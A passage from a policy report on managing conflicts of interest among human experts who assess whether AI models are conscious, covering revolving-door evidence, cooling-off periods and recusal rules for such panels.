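These findings conflict less than they seem to. Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that the SEC lawyers' toughness wasn't aimed at any particular defendant, whereas the patent and credit studies examined how people treated the specific firm that later hired them. An ambitious official could be rigorous in most cases and still be lenient toward a prospective employer. A consciousness panel should worry most about that leniency, because the developer whose model assessors are judging may also be one they would like to work for.

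### Loyalty to colleagues or to a theory

These studies count only fees, shares and job moves. Loyalty is much harder to measure. An assessor would probably be gentler with a study that a close friend designed, but the drug, patent and credit data don't show how much gentler.

Attachment to a theory has at least received some official attention. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, a chapter on the FDA's committees, distinguishes financial conflict from "intellectual bias", which affects members who arrive already convinced, but it gives financial conflict more attention than any other subject. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines*, an article about a disputed set of medical guidelines, cites a warning that researchers who have staked their careers on a theory are likely to resist evidence that their whole field has found nothing. The warning is supported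 by examples, but not by an estimate of how large the effect is.

In AI consciousness, loyalty to a theory could bias a judgement more than money does, because the result depends heavily on the weight each theory gets. A philosopher who has spent 20 years arguing that only living things can be conscious will probably not give the opposite view equal weight, and neither will a committed functionalist. Excluding people for this would be unreasonable, since anyone who knows the subject well has opinions about it. A panel can instead choose members who disagree with each other and ask each of them to report how their verdict would change under a theory they reject.

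### How far the evidence carries over to AI consciousness

AI developers don't all want the same verdict on consciousness, so the direction of bias is harder to predict than in votes on drug approval, where the company wants its drug approved. An assessor hoping to please Microsoft AI might lean towards denying consciousness, given Suleyman's public position. One hoping to please Anthropic might lean towards serious uncertainty that calls only for precautions that are easy to take. If a developer has said little, the organiser can't predict the direction. It would help to note each developer's public position in the register on the day the assessment starts, so that nobody has to reconstruct it afterwards.

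Some critics think developers do share a preference. *To Land a Job in AI, Try Reading Kant* quotes David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, who sees an "elective affinity" between philosophers open to artificial minds and executives who profit from hype. Leslie may be right about some executives, but Suleyman is an exception. Leslie also describes the same problem as η in the patent model. If a developer mostly hires people who already take machine consciousness seriously, its staff will differ from outsiders even if the salary has never changed anyone's opinion.

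A survey comparing developers' staff with outside specialists could not by itself show whether working for a developer changes people's judgement. The two groups might differ because developers hire people who already hold different views. Researchers would need to question the same people before and after they joined, and again after they left.

In most of the other fields, later events also provide some check on a judgement. Weak patents attract few citations, companies with inflated ratings may default, and harmful drugs injure people. A rating analyst can therefore build a reputation for being right, which is part of why the prospect of a job can improve the work. An AI consciousness assessor can show skill only in the parts that others can check, such as by finding a flaw in a developer's experiment. The hope of a job may therefore encourage careful technical work but do little to keep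 the final judgement impartial, and favouritism would be hardest to detect there.

Panels won't be able to measure their own bias soon either. Suppose that assessors without ties reach a certain verdict 50% of the time and assessors with ties reach it 60% of the time, a gap close to Pham-Kanter's. A standard formula gives the number of verdicts needed from each group for a good chance (80%) of detecting the difference:

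n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 384

If the field held four assessments a year, each with two members who had ties, it would collect eight verdicts a year from such members and need 48 years to collect enough. By then the models, the theories and most of the panel would have changed, so an organiser has to use evidence from other fields, despite its faults.

### The open letter and the argument about academic incentives

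In July 2026 the philosophers of science Cailin O'Connor and Craig Callender asked philosophy journals to make authors disclose their ties to industry. O'Connor says in UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026) that connections between industry and philosophy have grown a great deal in the past five years. Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest* reprints the list of ties authors would have to declare. It covers pay, grants, investments, former posts, unpaid consulting, access to data or models, and close relationships with a company's employees.

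O'Connor and Callender base their case on the tobacco industry, which kept doubts about the harms of smoking alive for decades. They argue that a company can distort research without changing any researcher's mind by funding the work that suits it, as soft drink makers do when they support research on exercise. A developer could do the same by funding sincere researchers whose theories happen to give convenient answers. These researchers would pass any test of personal honesty, and even Kanter's comparison of the same person at different times would find nothing, because nobody's opinion had changed. The distortion would show up only in which researchers had the money to keep working on the subject.

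In a reply titled *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, the philosopher Victor Kumar supports disclosure but thinks that industry money is a minor influence compared with academic incentives to oppose AI. Kumar says that journals are far more likely to publish a paper that criticises AI than one that praises it, and that grants go to people who can describe an ethical problem. On this view, academics also have personal reasons to be hostile, since chatbots have disrupted their teaching and may lower their status. If so, a few enthusiasts with industry funding would make the literature slightly less lopsided. Kumar also fears that disclosure will lead to bans or informal punishment of people who work with developers.

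Callender answered that a minority can do great damage even if Kumar is right about the majority. Public and charitable money paid for most of the research that linked smoking to lung cancer, but a handful of scientists greatly increased public doubt about climate change. Companies could quote their work to legislators and journalists, who could not easily tell how small the minority was. Kumar replied that the professional and social incentives were still the larger distortion.

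Callender's argument is the stronger one for a consciousness panel. A single member makes up a fifth of a five-person panel, and a developer can quote one favourable report for years. Kumar's point about incentives may well be true of AI ethics in general, although the essay supports it with a list of critical topics rather than a count of papers. It is much less clear how those incentives would affect a verdict on consciousness. A philosopher who dislikes the industry could call talk of machine feelings marketing, or could accuse developers of mistreating beings that might suffer, and either paper would be critical of AI.

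Kumar has a stronger case for treating other funders equally. The essay declares a grant from the John Templeton Foundation and says its author has no industry money, and a panel should want the same kind of statement from everybody. A charity that pays for most research on AI welfare could shape the pool of qualified experts as much as a developer could. Callender says that the letter asks only for transparency, and he mentions measures that stop short of a ban. The University of California, for example, can accept tobacco money, but doing so triggers a special review.

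### Ranking the ties by strength of evidence

The rows below rank ties by how well researchers have measured their effects, not by the size of those effects. An organiser should be most confident about the top rows, but a tie near the bottom could still do more harm in a particular case. All the rows concern an assessor judging one developer's model.

| Rank | Tie | Best evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
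| 1 | A realistic hope of a job at that developer | Tabakovic and Wollmann found 12.6% to 17.6% more patents for later employers, and Cornaggia and colleagues found the same direction of bias in credit ratings | deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers who moved to private practice had been tougher |
| 2 | An advisory role at that developer, or shares in it, without similar ties to its competitors | Pham-Kanter found an odds ratio of 4.97 for advisory boards, and more favourable votes from part-owners | The margin of error is very wide |
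| 3 | Other fees or grants from that developer alone | Pham-Kanter found an odds ratio of 1.49 for sponsor-only interests of all kinds, and the 2026 analysis found a gap of 15 points for sponsor ties | Gentilini and colleagues judged the evidence on members' votes mixed |
| 4 | Ties to its competitors, or to several developers | The 2026 analysis found no effect from competitor ties | Lurie and colleagues found that members with competitor ties were 20% more likely to favour the drug |
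| 5 | Loyalty to colleagues or to a theory | Arguments and individual examples | The effect could be larger than any of the others |

The table omits two common ties, current and past employment by the company under review. The FDA studies can't show how a current salary would affect a verdict, because a drug company's employees don't vote on its drugs. Still, it would be strange to treat a salary as a weaker tie than a consulting fee. None of these studies isolates the effect of past employment. The patent and credit results concern jobs that people were about to take, so applying them to jobs that people have already left would be guesswork.

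The four researchers whom the strictest rule would exclude mostly fall near the bottom of the table. Berg's joint work with Google researchers is a tie to colleagues that would matter mainly if the panel were assessing a Google model. Chalmers's tie to Anthropic belongs in the third row only if some of the company's money reached Chalmers. Butlin and Long are harder to place until Anthropic or Eleos says whether the assessments were paid work. Relias Media quotes Pham-Kanter's warning against simply counting ties: "We will lose some good along with the bad."

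## Setting a cooling-off period before and after an assessment

A cooling-off period before an assessment gives a former employee's loyalties time to fade before they judge the developer's models. A period after it makes a job at the developer a more distant prospect while the assessor is writing the report. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend both for people who audit AI companies' safety and security. A consciousness panel has far fewer people to draw on, so its organiser needs to know how much bias each period removes and how many assessors the panel would lose because of it.

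### How long loyalty and knowledge last

The closest evidence on the effect of a former job comes from a study of accountants at the SEC. McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight* describes how Matthew Kubic, Rui Silva and Sara Toynbee compiled 14 years of employment records for more than 250 accountants who reviewed companies' financial statements. Many reviewers had come from the Big Four accounting firms and sometimes reviewed a company their old firm had audited. Teams with such a reviewer flagged errors 16% to 19% of the time, compared with 32% for teams without one.

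These reviewers had no financial reason to be lenient, and Toynbee suspects that they didn't intend to be. They may also have missed errors because their old firm had trained them to read the accounts the way its auditors did. A former Anthropic researcher could similarly miss flaws in one of Anthropic's experiments because they learned to design experiments the same way.

The effect was strongest in a reviewer's first three to five years at the SEC, but the agency seems to avoid the most obvious conflicts only in the first year. New reviewers had a 3% chance of being assigned a company that their former employer had audited, and by their second year the chance was 25%. In McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, one of the researchers warns that the usual cooling-off periods of one to two years may underestimate how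 long professional loyalties last. One study of accountants can't settle how long the period should be for AI assessors, but it gives reason to doubt that a year is enough.

Knowledge of a particular model goes out of date much sooner. Brundage and colleagues note that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their systems. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues want evaluators to review their findings whenever a developer deploys an updated version. Anthropic went from Claude Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 between April and November 2026. Someone who left Anthropic that April and waited two years would then have first-hand knowledge only of much older models. If the panel counted only technical work from the past two years, anything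 they had published before leaving would no longer qualify them.

Some of a former insider's knowledge would still be useful after the wait, such as a general sense of how training produces a model's statements about itself, and they could keep up by studying models whose internals are public. But a panel wants former insiders mainly for their inside knowledge, which goes out of date fastest. A two-year wait before joining could therefore remove most of their expertise but leave much of their loyalty to the developer.

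A shorter wait is less useful but still helps. After a year, the developer will probably have replaced the models that the person helped to build, so the person is less likely to be judging their own work. They will also have had time to finish any paid handover and sell any shares. The waiting period should start when the last of these ties ends, since someone who resigns in March but consults for the developer until September is still working for it in the meantime.

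### How many people an entry wait removes

The average number of people whom an entry wait keeps off panels is easy to calculate:

people waiting = people leaving developers each year × length of the wait in years

With a two-year wait, everyone who left this year or last year is still waiting. In an invented field of 60 qualified people, suppose that 20 have current ties to developers and that 5 leave developers each year. A two-year wait covering every developer would leave:

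60 − 20 − (5 × 2) = 30

A one-year wait would leave 35 specialists. These figures are averages, and the actual number in a small field can differ widely from them. If a developer closed its model welfare team, several specialists might start waiting in the same month. The organiser should count as leavers only those who have stopped working for developers altogether, because someone who moves from one developer to another still has a tie and is already among the 20.

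Five leavers a year may be too high an estimate for the field today, since the moves recorded above include only two from a developer to an assessor, Campbell's and Plunkett's. The number will probably grow as some of the specialists developers hired in 2026 leave.

### Whether exit rules deter good assessors

An exit rule excludes only the people who refuse to serve under it. If 40% of the 30 people in the example refused, 18 would remain. That is enough for three panels of five if nearly all of them are free and they happen to have the right mix of expertise.

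The 40% is invented, and the figures from American politics are lower. Forty US states restrict what former officials can do after leaving office, most often by making them wait before lobbying. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) compared legislators in states that had adopted such laws with those in states that adopted them later or never, from 1968 to 2022. The laws delayed lobbying careers, reducing the share of former legislators who registered as lobbyists within a year of leaving by 3.9 percentage points, from 6.1%. But the average number of new candidates also fell by 0.14, from 0.92, or about 15%. A loss of 15% would leave 25 or 26 of the 30 possible assessors.

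Moderates and independents were the most likely to stay away. Fisman and colleagues explain this with a model in which people with extreme views run for office out of conviction, so losing a lobbying job matters less to them. An exit rule might similarly deter the undecided researchers a consciousness panel needs. A philosopher who is certain that machines can't feel, or that they already do, has a reason to serve despite the rule, while an undecided researcher with good career prospects has less reason to.

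In Italy, by contrast, candidates for mayor became better educated after a 2013 law made mayors of towns with more than 15,000 inhabitants wait before taking senior posts in state-owned companies or the public administration. *Jumping Without Parachutes* (Gamalerio and Trombetta, 2025) compared towns just above and just below that size, before and after the law, and found an average increase of about two years of schooling. Gamalerio and Trombetta argue that less educated politicians had relied most on these posts as a fallback after leaving office, so the law deterred more of them than of their better educated rivals.

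AI developers choose consciousness experts for their skill, so the American case is probably the better guide. The strongest candidates for a panel are also the people developers most want to hire. But the American evidence doesn't show that exit rules drive away the most capable people, because Fisman and colleagues got mixed results when they used education to measure candidates' quality.

Legislators also get a full-time career, or at least a seat and some power, in exchange for accepting the wait. An assessor might get a few weeks of work and then lose a year's access to some of the best-paid jobs in the field, so the share who refuse could easily be above 15%. The organiser can find out by asking candidates whether they would serve with no exit wait, a one-year wait or a two-year wait.

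South Korea has a stricter rule. Under the Ministry of Personnel Management's *Employment Restrictions for Retired Civil Servants*, officials check whether a retired civil servant's new job is closely related to work they did in their last five years of service. The restriction lasts three years. The South Korean newspaper Asia Economy quotes a senior official who thinks the restriction puts people off becoming ministers: "who would prefer that?" The newspaper also reports that 27 people turned down ministerial posts under President Moon Jae-in, more than under any earlier government. Some may have had other reasons, so the number doesn't show how much the restriction contributed.

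### Whether exit rules change what officials do

An exit rule is worth these refusals only if it makes the remaining assessors more impartial. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) tested this with payroll records for the US government's civilian workforce from 2004 to 2021. Federal officials whose basic salary reaches a threshold ($172,400 in 2021) may not contact their old agency on official business for a year after leaving. If officials didn't care about future jobs, they would have no reason to keep their salaries below that threshold.

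In 33 agencies, salaries clustered just below the salary threshold at which the cooling-off rule applied. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that 49% of staff in those agencies accepted about $6,400 less in pay to avoid the rule. The SEC was exempt at first, and its salaries showed no such cluster until it lost the exemption. Its lawyers above the threshold then brought more enforcement actions, which suggests that the prospect of outside jobs had been making them lenient.

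Kalmenovitz and colleagues also modeled how officials would respond to other rules. Extending the ban from one year to two would reduce leniency by only 0.5% and the supply of recruits by 0.13%. Both effects are small partly because officials can avoid a longer ban as easily as a short one, by keeping their salaries below the threshold. A longer wait might therefore have more effect on a panel whose members couldn't avoid it. The same problem would arise if an exit rule covered only the people who signed the final report, because some members would do the work without signing. A rule covering everyone who sees confidential evidence would be harder to avoid.

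In an earlier draft from July 2023, Kalmenovitz and colleagues compared a longer ban with closer monitoring. Doubling what officials stood to lose by being lenient cut leniency by about half, while doubling the length of the ban cut it by 0.11%. Closer monitoring also reduced the supply of recruits by 3%. A consciousness panel can't monitor leniency nearly as well, but it could ask a second specialist to check each member's technical claims and publish any disagreement.

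Research on other officials has given mixed results. Fisman and colleagues summarise a study by Brancaccio and Kang of state rules that limit which jobs officials who issue municipal bonds can take after leaving their posts. The bonds became simpler after the rules came in, as would be expected if the banks that sell them had less influence. An earlier study by Law and Long found that similar rules for utility regulators had little effect on electricity prices.

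One year is a reasonable wait after an assessment, since the bias among credit and stock analysts appeared in their last year before moving. An assessor who can't join the developer for a year after the report has much less to gain from pleasing it while writing. American states usually make former politicians wait one or two years before lobbying, according to Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *From Politician to Lobbyist*, though Florida requires six. The usual argument for these waits is that a former politician's connections lose value with time.

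Employers may, however, be paying for knowledge rather than connections. In *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, Emery and Faccio (2025) traced the careers of 420,153 people in top corporate positions. Firms were more likely to win government contracts after appointing a former regulator who had left their agency within the past two years, which Emery and Faccio attribute to the regulator's knowledge. A developer might similarly want a former assessor's knowledge to improve its own welfare assessments, and a long exit wait would block that too.

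### One developer or all of them

A cooling-off period can cover only the developer whose model is being assessed, or every developer. The evidence mostly supports the narrower scope, because the bias researchers have measured was mainly towards the firms people had ties to. But patent examiners also favoured other firms near their eventual employer, and an exit rule covering only one developer would miss such leniency.

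The narrower version also keeps a lot of people eligible. The table uses the same 60 people, 20 current ties and 5 leavers a year as before, with the leavers split equally among five developers. All the numbers are invented.

| Length of entry wait | People left if it covers all developers | People left if it covers one developer |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 35 | 39 |
| Two years | 30 | 38 |
| Three years | 25 | 37 |
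| Five years | 15 | 35 |

A five-year wait for people who left one developer keeps as many people eligible as a one-year wait for people who left any developer. Limiting the wait to one developer keeps fewer extra people eligible if most leavers come from that company. If three of the five people who leave developers each year left Anthropic, a two-year wait would keep six people off a panel on Claude and leave 34 eligible.

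A one-developer wait also lets people stay in practice and learn about current systems by assessing other developers' models. As in the register, "one developer" has to mean the whole corporate group. The organiser should decide in advance how to treat large investors, such as Microsoft in Anthropic's case.

### Which work to bar

US law sets different waiting periods for different kinds of work. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the "Revolving Door" in Cabinet Departments* explains that former officials may never represent a private party on a specific matter they handled in government. The ban lasts two years for a broader range of issues. The one-year ban that Kalmenovitz and colleagues studied is looser in one respect, because a former SEC lawyer can advise colleagues as long as the lawyer doesn't deal with the agency personally.

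An entry rule for a consciousness panel could use similar grades. Someone who helped to build a model, or to write the document describing its character, should never vote on that model. During the cooling-off period, they should not vote on the developer's other models or draft the panel's conclusions about them. They could still answer factual questions, such as whether a particular phrase probably came from training. If they answered in writing and the panel published the exchange, other specialists could check the answers. The panel would get their knowledge while it was still current, without giving them a say in the verdict.

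An exit rule shouldn't make the same distinctions. It should bar former assessors from all jobs at the developer, not just those on its welfare team, because an assessor who wants to work there has the same reason to please the developer whichever team they hope to join. The rule should also cover consulting fees and personal research gifts, or the developer could use those to pay the person until the year was up.

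### Who pays, and who enforces the wait

Most people don't need to be paid during a cooling-off period. A researcher who has left a developer can take any job outside the industry, and the entry rule only stops them from assessing certain models. An assessor with a university post keeps that salary during the wait after an assessment and only loses the chance to earn more.

Full-time assessors are in a harder position, especially if their contract ends with the assessment. Promising one of them a year's pay, at a hypothetical $150,000, would commit a panel to about half of what Eleos spent in 2024. The panel could instead help the assessor find a research post elsewhere, or offer part of their pay while they were out of work. The developer should not pay, because the assessor would then finish the report knowing that the company was about to support them for a year.

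Asia Economy's *Stricter Employment Restrictions for Retired Public Officials* describes South Korean financial officials who wait at public or private research institutes, including Samsung Global Research, when it isn't clear whether the restrictions on retired officials cover the job they want. The government's ethics committee can also block moves to these institutes. In August 2026 it barred a former vice minister of trade, industry and energy from an advisory job at Samsung Global Research, according to Financial News' *Police retirees blocked from moving to major companies and law firms* (2026). A consciousness panel should likewise check who funds an institute before it counts a post there as a cooling-off period.

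The committee restricted 10 of the 94 jobs it reviewed that month and rejected another 10. By contrast, *Retired Financial Authorities*, by Park and Koo, found that 97.8% of the 92 reviews of former financial regulators since 2017 had ended in approval. The committee may have been lax with them, but people who expect a refusal may also not apply, so the approval rate alone doesn't show how well the rule works.

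A panel lacks a state's power to enforce a cooling-off period. An American official who breaks the one-year ban risks a fine and prison, while an assessor who breaks a promise to a panel risks mainly embarrassment. Courts may not enforce that promise either, because California, where several large developers are based, voids most contracts that stop people from taking a job. In September 2026, California passed a law that lets organisations apply for official status as independent verifiers of AI systems. Applicants have to show they are expert and independent, Kalkar and colleagues report, but developers don't have to use the verifiers.

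Publicity is more practical. The panel could tell candidates that it will check its former members' jobs a year after each report and publish what it finds. If a former member had joined the developer before the cooling-off period ended, someone with no ties to the developer could review that member's part of the assessment, and the panel would add the result to the report. The panel could also ask developers to declare any job talks with its members. A developer that wants outsiders to trust its next assessment has some reason to comply.

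### People who never leave

All these waits start when a tie ends, which may not happen for many years if someone works for a university and a developer at the same time. Shevlin still leads the educational programme of a research centre at Cambridge, Varsity reports, and Lederman also combines a university post with a developer job. Neither can begin even a short entry wait while holding both jobs.

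A carelessly written rule would treat people with joint posts more leniently than people who have resigned. If the panel looked only at a candidate's main employer, a professor who spent two days a week at a developer would count as an academic, while a colleague who had quit the same developer last month would have to wait. The rule should treat anyone with a joint post as a current employee of the developer, however little time they spend there. A cut-off at, say, one day a week would invite people to arrange their contracts around it, as federal officials did with their salaries. Unpaid leave from the developer shouldn't start the cooling-off period either, since the person expects to go back.

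Joint posts let people see a developer's systems from the inside without giving up teaching, and their students benefit too. But each new post takes someone out of the pool for as long as it lasts. If five more of the 60 people in the example took joint posts, 25 would have current ties, and a two-year wait for all developers would leave 25 people eligible instead of 30. Those five would be ineligible even without a wait.

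Here too it matters whether the rule covers one developer or all of them. If it covers all of them, any developer that hires an expert part-time removes that person from every panel in the field, even if it doesn't intend to influence anyone. If it covers only one, Shevlin could not assess Gemini but could be considered for a panel on Claude. The evidence on ties to competitors is too mixed to justify excluding everyone who has one, though some readers would object to the narrower rule.

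### A short narrow wait or a long general one

The best argument for a long general wait is that loyalty fades slowly. Three years would cover much of the period in which the SEC's reviewers were most lenient, and applying the wait to all developers would exclude people attached to the industry as a whole. In the invented example, this would leave 25 people before any refusals. None of them would have worked for any developer in the past three years, so few would know from experience how a developer trains and tests a current model.

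A one-year wait for former staff of one developer would leave 39 people. Some loyalty to that developer would remain, but the panel would still have recent insiders from other companies who could spot a weak experiment. If the organiser can exclude more people, lengthening the wait is better than extending it to every developer. Lengthening the entry wait from one year to three would exclude two more people in the example, while applying a one-year wait to every developer would exclude four more. The longer wait also addresses a bias that researchers have measured, whereas the broader one guards mainly against a general sympathy for the industry, which an assessor could have without ever working in it.

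## Writing recusal rules for a field where most people have worked together

A cooling-off period deals with jobs that have ended or might begin. Recusal covers ties that have no clear end from which to count a waiting period, such as a marriage or a long run of papers written with a developer's staff. Before the panel sees any evidence, its organiser has to write down which ties require a member to stand aside, how far back the rule applies and whether a tie to a rival developer counts. The organiser also has to decide whether a recused member leaves altogether or may still give evidence without drafting or voting. Being strict on every point is hard in practice because most specialists in the field have worked together.

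### Trying the rules on one author list

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), published in September 2026 by 14 researchers, sets out a framework for assessing AI consciousness. It sorts theories by the level of description that each treats as critical, from outward behaviour up to an organism in its environment, then combines the weight given to each level with evidence about a particular system. The paper is research, not a commissioned assessment, and describes itself as academic inquiry rather than Google DeepMind policy, so no recusal rule applied. But it names many people an organiser would want for an assessment and gives their employers.

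Eight of the 14 list Google DeepMind as an affiliation, five of them alongside a university. Removing those eight from an assessment of a Google model would leave six. One of the six, Anil Seth, co-founded a company to develop "uncertainty-aware" AI and declares a stake in it. Removing Seth leaves five, just enough for a five-person panel if all of them are qualified, willing and available.

Four of those five share a listed institute with one of the Google authors. Excluding them leaves only Arvo Muñoz Morán of Rethink Priorities, who wrote this paper with eight Google DeepMind researchers, so also barring recent co-authors would leave nobody.

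The table shows the same exercise for Claude, first with staff of rival developers admitted and then with them barred. Each row adds a rule to those above it.

| Who stands aside | Google model | Claude, rivals' staff admitted | Claude, rivals' staff barred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of the developer, and of rivals where the column bars them | 6 | 14 | 6 |
| Anyone who declares a stake in another AI company | 5 | 13 | 5 |
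| Anyone who shares a listed institute with those staff | 1 | 13 | 1 |
| Recent co-authors of those staff | 0 | 13 | 0 |

The figure of 13 is an upper limit, because although none of the authors lists Anthropic, some may have consulted for it or written other papers with its staff. Google is also an investor in Anthropic as well as a competitor. Anthropic would have good reason to keep a competitor's staff away from the internals of an unreleased model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) counts exposure of trade secrets among the main risks of giving even independent evaluators employee-like access. A Google employee on a Claude panel might therefore see only the public evidence.

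In the Google column, the two rules about working near or with Google staff account for the entire fall from five people to none. These rules guard against loyalty to colleagues, which is the tie with the least evidence behind it, so they do the most damage even though their benefit is the least certain.

### Which ties should count

The worry behind a co-author rule is reasonable. Kalkar and colleagues, writing about independent verification organisations (licensed outside bodies that would check AI systems against set criteria), describe a pool of evaluators that overlaps heavily with developers' staff. They cite researchers who see "much cultural or social entanglement" between the two groups and fear that everyone will make the same assumptions. But a paper with 14 authors is poor evidence that any two of them are close, since some may have exchanged only a few comments on a draft.

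Medical panels offer a narrower rule, under which people do not judge their own work. The panel behind the *Saudi Critical Care Society clinical practice guidelines* on preventing blood clots in trauma patients barred direct financial conflicts. Members who had led research directly relevant to a recommendation could stay on the panel but could not vote on that recommendation. A German cancer panel divided its work by chapter, and its two coordinators abstained from voting on the only two chapters where they had relevant ties, according to *Evidence-based guideline diagnosis, treatment, prevention and aftercare of oropharyngeal and hypopharyngeal carcinoma*.

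A consciousness panel could do the same. If it scored a Google model using the framework from *From cacophony to hierarchy*, all 14 co-authors would stand aside while others judged whether the framework was sound. Co-authors from outside Google could then return to examine the interviews and behavioural tests, unless they had another tie. This rule is easier to justify than a general bar on co-authors, because researchers already don't referee their own papers.

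Personal relationships need a separate question on the form. The funder Open Philanthropy asks staff who investigate grants to list any relatives, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and people they have mentored who are connected to their grants. Staff update the list once a year. A panel could use the same list but should ask again before each assessment, because a friend may have joined the developer since the last one. Having a partner or close friend at the developer should be enough for recusal. A former supervisor who works there should go in the register, and the organiser should ask whether the panel member is still in regular contact with them.

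Recusal rules can reasonably look back three years for fees, grants and joint papers. Declarations in the antithrombotic guidelines described below covered the same period, and people can usually remember and document that much. Having written a study that the panel is weighing should count no matter how long ago it was, as should having worked on the model itself.

Barring everyone who works for a rival developer would go too far, but a panel assessing Claude that included three Google employees would convince few readers. One compromise is to allow at most one current employee of a rival on a panel of five, and not to let that person lead it. With one vote in five, that person could not decide the outcome alone. The organiser would still have to explain choosing them if an equally good candidate who didn't work for a rival was available.

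Someone from outside the panel who has no part in the assessment should apply these rules. In the German guideline, one of the two coordinators with ties also helped to assess everyone's declarations. Nothing suggests that this affected the result, but a panel can easily avoid the arrangement.

### Keeping people's knowledge without giving them the decision

Brundage and colleagues propose graded conflict-of-interest rules for audits of AI companies' safety and security. The lead auditor must hold no direct equity in the audited company and must disclose any indirect conflict. Other people on the audit may hold shares if they disclose them, because so many experts hold shares in AI companies that excluding them all could leave too few auditors. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many experts, recent employees can work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task. The auditors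 should prominently explain any such departure from normal practice.

The most obvious way to evade this system is for a lead auditor with no ties to put their name on work that a subcontractor controls. Brundage and colleagues accept this risk but point out that it exists under any set of rules. They suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. A consciousness panel could also publish who drafted each part of its report.

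Evaluators handle ties to developers differently. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) commits the organisation to recusing anyone with a financial interest in a developer from evaluations of that developer. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, promises to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. It also refuses donations from employees of leading AI companies.

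Another option is to keep people with ties as full authors and tell the reviewers about those ties. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) has 12 authors, three of whom work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers. Some of the paper's recommendations could expand Irregular's market. The research institute RAND gave the reviewers the full disclosure statement before they started. It asked them whether the method could have favoured the authors' interests and whether the evidence supported the recommendations.

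Review works best when a biased choice leaves a visible trace, such as a badly designed survey. A reviewer would struggle to show that an assessor had interpreted a theory of consciousness slightly too loosely. Reviewing also occupies experts without ties, whom the panel may need as members.

An easier check is to calculate the result with and without the people who have ties. Suppose five members put the probability that a model is conscious at 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 40%, and the member who said 40% has a tie to the developer. The average is 17% with that member and about 11% without, while the median is 10% either way. Publishing both averages and both medians would let readers see how much the tie could affect the result, but it would not remove any influence the member had on the other four during discussion.

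### How limited roles worked in the antithrombotic guidelines

The American College of Chest Physicians tried a graded system in its 2012 guidelines on antithrombotic drugs, which prevent and treat blood clots. The College first rejected 13 of 150 nominees for excessive financial ties. It then put a methodologist without ties in charge of each of the 14 chapters that made recommendations. The methodologists were specialists in evaluating medical research, and each had a deputy who was an expert on the subject and might have ties. Members with a tie to a particular question could help gather and interpret the evidence, but the rules barred them from the vote and the discussion that settled the recommendation.

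In practice, the chapters often ignored the second half of this rule. Neumann and co-workers interviewed eight methodologists and seven leading subject experts for a doctoral thesis, and six people in each group thought the panels had applied the restrictions loosely. One methodologist admitted to being "a little bit lenient" and letting everybody keep commenting until the group was happy. The ban on voting mattered little because the panels settled most questions by consensus. Only nine of the 628 recommendations went to a formal vote at the final conference.

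Many members with ties voted even then. In *Low anonymous voting compliance with the novel policy for managing conflicts*, Neumann, Akl and colleagues (2013) compared attendees' votes with ties they had declared or mentioned in their publications. The votes were anonymous, and the organisers relied on repeated reminders. In seven of the eight votes they could analyse, 5% to 33% of those who should have abstained did so. In the eighth, all 14 members with ties abstained, possibly because one attendee had publicly told another, "You are conflicted", although the researchers may also have missed ties on that question.

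Two of the eight results could have been different if every ineligible vote had gone to the winning side. In one of them, 18 people with ties voted on a question decided by nine votes. Nine of the 18 had ties to the makers of both treatments, so it isn't clear which way their financial ties would have swayed them. Dozens of people voted on each question, which limited the effect of ineligible votes, but on a panel of five, a single one could decide the result.

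The guidelines did become more cautious. The panels graded 33% of recommendations as strong, down from 64% in the previous edition. Agoritsas, Neumann and colleagues (2017), in *Guideline conflict of interest management and methodology*, attribute the change to both the conflict rules and the method. The new edition restricted people with ties and also graded evidence more strictly, so the fall doesn't show what the restrictions achieved by themselves.

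The policy also lost some goodwill among experts. Six of the ten leading experts came to favour it, but four remained sceptical, and one said that some colleagues never fully engaged because they felt cut off. The methodologist and the expert clashed on two chapters, and those involved did not want to work on the next edition. A field with 20 to 60 qualified people would struggle if it lost many volunteers this way.

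Recusal also doesn't remove a person's influence elsewhere. *Venous thromboembolism prophylaxis may cause more harm than benefit* reports that one expert, whose role in the guidelines was restricted, was also first author of a Canadian guide published three months later and partly funded by a drug company. A recused consciousness expert could likewise publish a competing assessment on the day the panel reports.

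Even the sceptical experts valued having a methodologist without ties, and Neumann and co-workers think this may have protected the guidelines more than the restrictions did. A consciousness panel should also have one, but should expect less from the role, because the methodologists had an established system for grading medical evidence and there is nothing comparable for judging from interviews and brain theories whether a machine is conscious. A leader without ties could make colleagues explain each step and catch a badly controlled experiment, but the choice between theories would still depend on the members' judgement.

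The voting problem is easier to fix. The panel could record votes by name, and the organiser could read out who is ineligible before the panel discusses each question. Members with ties would present their evidence, take questions and then leave the room. These rules rely on somebody having checked the register of members' ties. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* examined 45 Danish guidelines and found ties for 135 of their 254 authors, but only one guideline included a conflict-of-interest statement.

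A recusal rule on these lines might look like this:

| Tie to the developer under assessment | How far back | What the person may do |
|---|---|---|
| Job there, including a joint post | Current, or within the cooling-off period | Answer factual questions in writing |
| Work on the model itself | No limit | Answer factual questions in writing |
| Partner or close friend on its staff | Current | Nothing on that developer's models |
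| Fee or personal grant from it | Three years | Give evidence, but not draft or vote |
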